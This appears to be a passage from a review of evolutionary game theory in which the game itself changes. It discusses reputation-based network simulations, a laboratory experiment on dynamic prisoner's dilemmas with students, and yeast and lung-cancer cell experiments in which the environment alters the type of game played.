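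### Reputation from the neighbourhood

In *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) combined reputation with donation games that change on each link. In most of their simulations, two partners play the richer game after mutual cooperation and the poorer one after anything else. A player's reputation depends on how many neighbours cooperate, regardless of what the player does. It tends to fall if no neighbour cooperates and rises fastest if at least three do. A defector surrounded by cooperators therefore gains reputation as quickly as a cooperator would in the same position.

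Reputation still helps cooperators because they tend to have more cooperating neighbours. Players in this model prefer to compare themselves with neighbours who have high payoffs and reputations, and the decision to copy can also depend on both. Giving reputation more weight in that decision increased cooperation on a lattice and a small-world network, each with 1,600 players. The difference between the two benefits had a larger effect. With c = 1, cooperators took over completely on both networks when this difference was above 1.6.

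Near that gap, chance still decided some runs on the lattice. With benefits of 2.5 and 1.1, 938 of 1,000 runs ended in full cooperation and 62 in full defection. Raising the richer benefit to 2.8 increased the cooperative runs to 998. Raising both benefits together had much less effect on the lattice. In a version with three games, benefits of 10, 9 and 8 still left more than 10 per cent of players defecting. A larger benefit in every game also rewards defectors with cooperating neighbours, whereas a larger gap rewards mutual cooperation.

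Zhang and colleagues' reputation model also has an exogenous version, in which the benefit changes at random for the whole network. The benefit is a fixed minimum plus a part that follows geometric Brownian motion, a process often used to model share prices, in which random percentage changes accumulate. The starting value of the benefit had little effect on cooperation on the lattice and a larger one on the small-world network.

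These simulations provide very little evidence about drift, because the fluctuations were tiny. The volatility was 0.0001, and the drift term was set so that the logarithm of the varying part had no trend. After 2,000 steps, that part would typically have changed by only 0.0001 × √2000, or about 0.45 per cent, so the players were in effect playing a fixed donation game.

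## Has switching between games been seen in people or living cells?

The results so far come from equations and computer simulations. Experiments on people can test some of them directly, because the experimenter sets the payoffs in money and chooses the rule for changing the game. With living cells, researchers usually have to infer the game by measuring how well each type of cell grows in different mixtures.

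### A dynamic prisoner's dilemma

Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, had 252 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Each student played 15 repeated games, with a new random match for each one. After every round, the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing. There was a low game and a high game, and the high game had an easy and a difficult version. Vespa and Wilson's 2018 draft gives the payoffs in US cents:

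| Game | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 30 | 125 | 60 |
| High, easy version | 180 | 75 | 250 | 150 |
| High, difficult version | 180 | 25 | 300 | 150 |

All three are prisoner's dilemmas, so the payoffs changed during the experiment but the type of game did not. Half the students had the easy version of the high game and half the difficult one. Each student also played under one of three transition rules:

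- Endogenous: pairs began in the low game, moved to the high game after both cooperated, and returned to the low game after both defected. If only one defected, the game stayed the same.
- Exogenous: pairs began in the low game, and in every later round chance picked the low or the high game with equal probability.
- Fixed: chance picked one game at the start, and the pair kept it until the end.

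To see how the rules change the incentives, suppose a player in the high game has a partner who uses Grim and so never forgives a defection. The player's expected earnings from that round onward, in cents, are as follows:

| Rule | Keep cooperating | Defect, easy version | Defect, difficult version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | 720 | 498 | 548 |
| Exogenous | 600 | 565 | 615 |
| Fixed | 720 | 700 | 750 |

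In the easy version, players never gain by defecting. In the difficult version, they gain by defecting under the exogenous and fixed rules, but not under the endogenous rule, because defecting there leads to mutual defection and then to the low game. Hilbe and colleagues' models of repeated play rely on the same deterrent.

The students largely followed these incentives. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in the last five repeated games, when the students had the most experience.

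| Rule | Easy: all rounds | Easy: low game | Easy: high game | Difficult: all rounds | Difficult: low game | Difficult: high game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | 63 | 48 | 76 | 61 | 62 | 61 |
| Exogenous | 56 | 61 | 48 | 38 | 47 | 26 |
| Fixed | 60 | 64 | 56 | 35 | 46 | 21 |

Making the high game more tempting reduced cooperation by 25 percentage points under the fixed rule and 18 under the exogenous rule, but only 2 under the endogenous rule. In the easy version, the differences between the three rules were small and not statistically significant.

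Hilbe and colleagues predicted that a changing game can produce more cooperation than either component game alone, unless the richer game can already sustain cooperation by itself. The experiment's results fit both parts of this prediction. In the difficult version, students cooperated 61 per cent of the time when their choices changed the game, compared with 46 and 21 per cent in the two fixed games. In the easy version, the changing game had no clear advantage. When the game switched regardless of their choices, students never cooperated more than in the more cooperative of the two fixed games. But the effects were much weaker than in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations.

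Under the endogenous rule, pairs reached the high game only by cooperating, so the 76 per cent in the easy version partly reflects which pairs got there. Vespa and Wilson therefore reweighted the other treatments to have the same mixture of low and high rounds, and the overall advantage of the endogenous rule remained.

The endogenous rule also made cooperation more profitable. A pair that always cooperated could expect to earn 167 per cent more than a pair that always defected, compared with 33 to 39 per cent more under the other rules. But this extra profit was just as large in the easy version, where the rule made little difference. Whether the threat of future losses outweighed the temptation to defect seems to have mattered more.

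### What the players responded to

The students responded strongly to their partners' choices as well as to the current game. Among players under the endogenous rule who had reached the high game in round 2 and cooperated there, about 96 per cent cooperated again in round 3 if their partner had also cooperated. If the partner had defected, only 24 per cent cooperated again in the easy version and 17 per cent in the difficult one.

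Vespa and Wilson also compared all the choices in the first five rounds with simple strategies. Strategies that permanently punish a defection, like Grim, matched 74 to 88 per cent of choices, depending on the treatment. The best strategy based only on the current game matched 57 to 65 per cent. Players in their earlier experiments, reported in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games* (2017), also tended towards conditional cooperation.

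Many students seem to have understood the endogenous rule from the instructions alone. In their first decision, 76 per cent cooperated under that rule in both versions, compared with 38 to 64 per cent in the low game under the other rules. The experiment is therefore good evidence about incentives, but it doesn't show strategies spreading because their users earn more, which is how they spread in the evolutionary models.

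One result conflicts with the theory. Students with the fixed rule faced the same low game in the easy and difficult versions, so pairs assigned to that game had no reason to behave differently between versions. Their behaviour didn't differ significantly at first, but by the last five repeated games, both partners cooperated in the first round of the low game 55 per cent of the time in the easy version and 32 per cent in the difficult one. Students who had played the high game more often in earlier matches were less likely to cooperate in the low game, which suggests that bad experiences in one game affected their behaviour in the other.

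The same thing happened within a single relationship when the game changed at random. Vespa and Wilson looked at pairs who both cooperated in round 1 and were in the low game in round 5. In the difficult version, 79 per cent were still cooperating under the fixed rule, but only 43 per cent under the exogenous rule. Strategies that cooperate in the low game and defect in the high one were stable in theory, but few pairs managed to treat the two games differently. Adding a harsh game may therefore reduce people's cooperation by more than the share of time they spend in it suggests.

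### Later experiments on people

A similar spillover appeared when people played two games at the same time. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025), players could give up 2 points so that another player gained 4 points in a high game, or 3 points in a low game. Those who played only the high game cooperated in it 78.6 per cent of the time. Among those who also played the low game, cooperation in the high game fell to 60.5 per cent with the same partner in both games and 62.4 per cent with different partners. The study's baseline model predicted the opposite. The games did not switch, but the result is a problem for models with a separate game on every link, because a person may not treat the links separately.

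Expectations about later games matter too. Kloosterman (2020), in *Cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a random element. Experienced players cooperated more in the treatments where, in theory, beliefs about the future favoured cooperation. But they also based their choices on past actions in ways that equilibrium theory doesn't predict, and kept cooperating after cooperation was no longer possible in equilibrium.

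People's choices can also affect the chance of a shared loss, as when neighbours maintain a flood defence. Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2026), in *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, tested this with groups of four. In some groups, cooperating made a damaging event less likely, and in others it made the damage smaller. Cooperation was higher and more stable in the groups where it made the event less likely.

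After a damaging event, defectors were more likely to start cooperating, and cooperators were more likely to stop. If no damage occurred, players tended to repeat their previous choice. Köke and colleagues explain this as simple learning, in which players judge a choice by how it turned out. The payoff table doesn't switch in their experiment. But if people react the same way to a change of game, a random move to a poorer game could make some players stop cooperating even when nobody had defected.

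None of these experiments moves people from one type of dilemma to another during play, but *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory* (2025) shows how much the type of game can matter. It compares four games with four counterparts in which cooperation was the only equilibrium, so that players had no better alternative. Cooperation was 48 to 56 per cent in the first four games and 89 to 95 per cent in their counterparts. This difference is larger than the effect of any transition rule in Vespa and Wilson's experiment, but it comes from comparing separate games, so we can't infer from it how quickly people would adapt after a switch.

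### Yeast that share sugar

Experiments have produced several types of game in one species of yeast. To grow on sucrose, a yeast cell needs the enzyme invertase, which splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. The reaction takes place near the cell wall, and about 99 per cent of these simple sugars drift away to other cells. A cell that makes invertase therefore uses its own resources to help feed others, which is a form of cooperation.

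In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) mixed yeast that made the enzyme invertase with a strain that didn't. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* reports that the two strains usually settled into a stable mixture, the outcome of a snowdrift game. Gore and colleagues inferred the game from which strain could spread when rare. They also changed the outcome by varying how much cooperation burdened the producers or how much glucose was in the medium.

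A simple model of the kind they used shows how this works. Let x be the share of producers, ε the fraction of its own sugar that a producer keeps, c the cost of making invertase and g the glucose already in the medium. If growth rises with the available sugar raised to a power a, the two types grow at rates

producer: [g + ε + (1 − ε)x]^a − c,

non-producer: [g + (1 − ε)x]^a.

If a = 1, the producer's advantage is always ε − c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is larger than ε and a harmony game when it is smaller, so the two types never coexist. But extra sugar helps a starving cell more than a well-fed one, so a is below 1. With a = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and no added glucose, a rare producer grows at 0.50 − c while the non-producers around it don't grow at all. Rare producers can therefore invade if c is below 0.50, and rare non-producers can invade if c is above 0.0015, which makes the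 game a snowdrift game for any c between these two values.

Adding glucose equal to a tenth of what a full population of producers would release (g = 0.1) lowers the highest cost at which rare producers can invade from 0.50 to about 0.01. At a cost of 0.05, the extra glucose turns the snowdrift game into a prisoner's dilemma, because non-producers no longer starve when producers are rare. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* describes the same three outcomes for this yeast: the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and a "mutually beneficial" game in which producers take over. The outcome depends on the cost of invertase and the share of sugar that producers capture.

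These experiments support the idea that a population's environment can determine which type of game it plays. They don't test the effect of switching, because the researchers compared cultures grown under different conditions instead of moving one culture back and forth between them.

### Yeast that change their own game

In the next experiment, the yeast's own growth changed the conditions. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, grew producers and non-producers together in sucrose. Every day, they diluted each culture 667-fold into fresh medium. They labelled the strains with different fluorescent colours to track both cell density and the share of producers.

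When producers are scarce, the medium contains little glucose. Producers grow slowly on the sugar they keep, and non-producers grow even more slowly. Once producers are dense enough, glucose becomes plentiful and non-producers grow faster because they don't use resources to make the enzyme. The situation changes from something like a harmony game to something like a prisoner's dilemma. However, Sanchez and Gore measured growth rather than the four payoffs that define a game, and used a model in which growth rates change when the density of producers crosses a threshold.

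They started 60 cultures with different densities and shares of producers and followed them for five days, or about 50 generations. Cultures that started with too few cells died out, even as their share of producers rose. The others spiralled towards a stable mixture with 8.6 per cent producers. A second set of 60 cultures, started near the mixture and followed for eight days, spiralled in the same way.

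The daily dilution helps explain why the mixture is stable. Both strains must multiply 667-fold each day to keep their numbers constant, so neither can outgrow the other all day. In the model, producers grow faster than non-producers early in the day, when the culture is thin, and more slowly later. The experimenters imposed the dilution, but the yeast's own numbers determined when the advantage passed from producers to non-producers.

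This tests the central idea of the environmental feedback models, that behaviour can change the conditions under which selection then acts. The spirals resemble the damped approach to a stable mix that Weitz and colleagues predict when a snowdrift game lies between the rich and depleted environments. They are not evidence for an endlessly growing oscillation. The match with that model is only qualitative, since the changing environment here includes the number of cells and a population can go extinct.

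The stable mixture was almost as dense as a culture of producers alone but much more fragile. After a single dilution by a factor of 32,000, all six cultures of pure producers recovered, but all six mixed cultures died out. Sanchez and Gore estimated that mixed cultures could withstand a shock only about a fifth as large as pure cultures could.

The speed of an outside change also mattered. When Sanchez and Gore raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in a single step, only one of six mixed cultures survived, but all six survived when they paused for ten days at 1,333-fold. The pause let the mixture adjust enough to survive the next step. Similarly, a long period in the snowdrift game can prepare a population for the stag hunt.

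The results may have little bearing on yeast outside the laboratory. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 wild strains and found that all of them produced invertase. They suggest that differences in invertase genes could instead reflect how much sucrose is available in different places.

Feedback with population size can also restore cooperation. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, engineered bacteria that share a substance they need to survive a lethal stress. The researchers found that non-producers can make the population collapse, but that this collapse can help producers persist. The effect requires spatial separation and a substance that the cells can't do without. Sparse populations recover in a similar way in Chen,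 Wu and Guan's lattice model.

### Lung cancer cells

Kaznatcheev and colleagues (2019), in *Fibroblasts and alectinib switch the evolutionary games played by non-small-cell lung cancer*, measured payoffs more directly. They grew two types of lung cancer cell together, one sensitive to the drug alectinib and one resistant to it. They did this in four environments, with or without the drug and with or without fibroblasts, which are connective tissue cells that can support a tumour.

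*Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics?* (Garjani, Dubbeldam and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's design. The experiment used eight starting mixtures of cells, from all resistant to all sensitive, with six copies of each in every environment. Fluorescent labels let the researchers measure both cell types every four hours for five days.

The payoff in this experiment is a cell type's growth rate. For each type, Kaznatcheev and colleagues fitted a straight line to its growth rate against the share of sensitive cells. The ends of each line give that type's payoffs against its own kind and against the other kind, so the two lines give all four payoffs.

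They found a Leader game when fibroblasts were present without the drug, and a Deadlock game in the other three environments. In a Leader game, T > S > R > P, so both members of a mixed pair do better than they would with their own type. Greed is positive and fear is negative, as in a snowdrift game, and the two types coexist. In a Deadlock game, T > P > R > S. One type does better whichever type it meets, and pairs of that type do better than pairs of the other, so there is no social dilemma. The resistant cells were the better-performing type, and the equation predicted that they would take over even without the drug.

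Adding fibroblasts to a drug-free culture therefore changed the type of game, and adding the drug as well changed it back. The games in the three Deadlock environments differed only in the sizes of their payoffs. The study supports the claim that outside conditions can switch a game, but neither game is one of the three dilemmas, and the cell types are not cooperators and defectors.

Part of the conclusion depends on the model. The replicator equation tracks only the shares of the two types, so Garjani and colleagues reanalysed the data with equations that also track their numbers. Their model also predicted coexistence with fibroblasts alone and a takeover by resistant cells whenever the drug was present. But with neither fibroblasts nor the drug, it predicted that a few sensitive cells would survive, whereas Kaznatcheev and colleagues had predicted that none would. If so, adding fibroblasts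 without the drug would change the proportions of the two types, but they would coexist either way.

Garjani and colleagues also have stronger evidence that the drug affects competition than that fibroblasts do. They estimated how much one sensitive cell holds back resistant cells, compared with an additional resistant cell. The drug raised this figure from 0.58 to 2.14. Fibroblasts had no statistically significant effect on competition between the two cell types. The predicted difference between the two drug-free environments comes from the median estimates.

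Changing the game might help treat cancer by stopping evolution from favouring resistance. Cleveland Clinic's article *Treat the Player, Treat the Game* describes this as the aim of Jacob Scott's team, which carried out the lung cancer study. Such a treatment would probably need a sequence of environments, like Helbing and Lozano's routes out of the prisoner's dilemma. The lung cancer experiment measured the game in each environment separately, so it can't show whether those measurements would predict how a population ends up after going through such a sequence.

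### Predictions without a direct test

None of these experiments tests the network thresholds of Su and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues, because the students in Vespa and Wilson's experiment played in isolated pairs and the yeast grew in shaken cultures where the cells shared one medium. The experiments also do not test Zhang and colleagues' prediction that the same transition rule helps cooperation in donation games and hinders it in snowdrift games.

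A direct test would need a separate, changing game on every link of a network and players who always cooperate or always defect. People rarely behave that way. If cooperation spread among people on such a network, it could be because they punished defectors, which the models leave out. Microbes that can't recognise their neighbours would avoid this problem, but a researcher would have to find a way to give each pair of neighbours its own environment.

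Weak selection is another obstacle. Even simulations needed a million or more runs per setting to detect the small differences in the chance of a takeover. A laboratory experiment would need stronger selection to produce a visible effect, and the exact thresholds might not apply under those conditions.

The evidence on the predictions about the speed of exogenous switching is only indirect. Vespa and Wilson's exogenous rule could change the game every round, while their fixed rule kept it the same for a whole relationship. After the reweighting, cooperation in the easy version was 55 per cent with random changes and 60 per cent with fixed games. In the difficult version, it was 36 per cent with random changes and 32 per cent with fixed games. These differences are within sampling error. They also come from people reasoning about their partners, whereas the models predict how selection acts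 on a population. None of the experiments above tested Feng and colleagues' drift among the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt.
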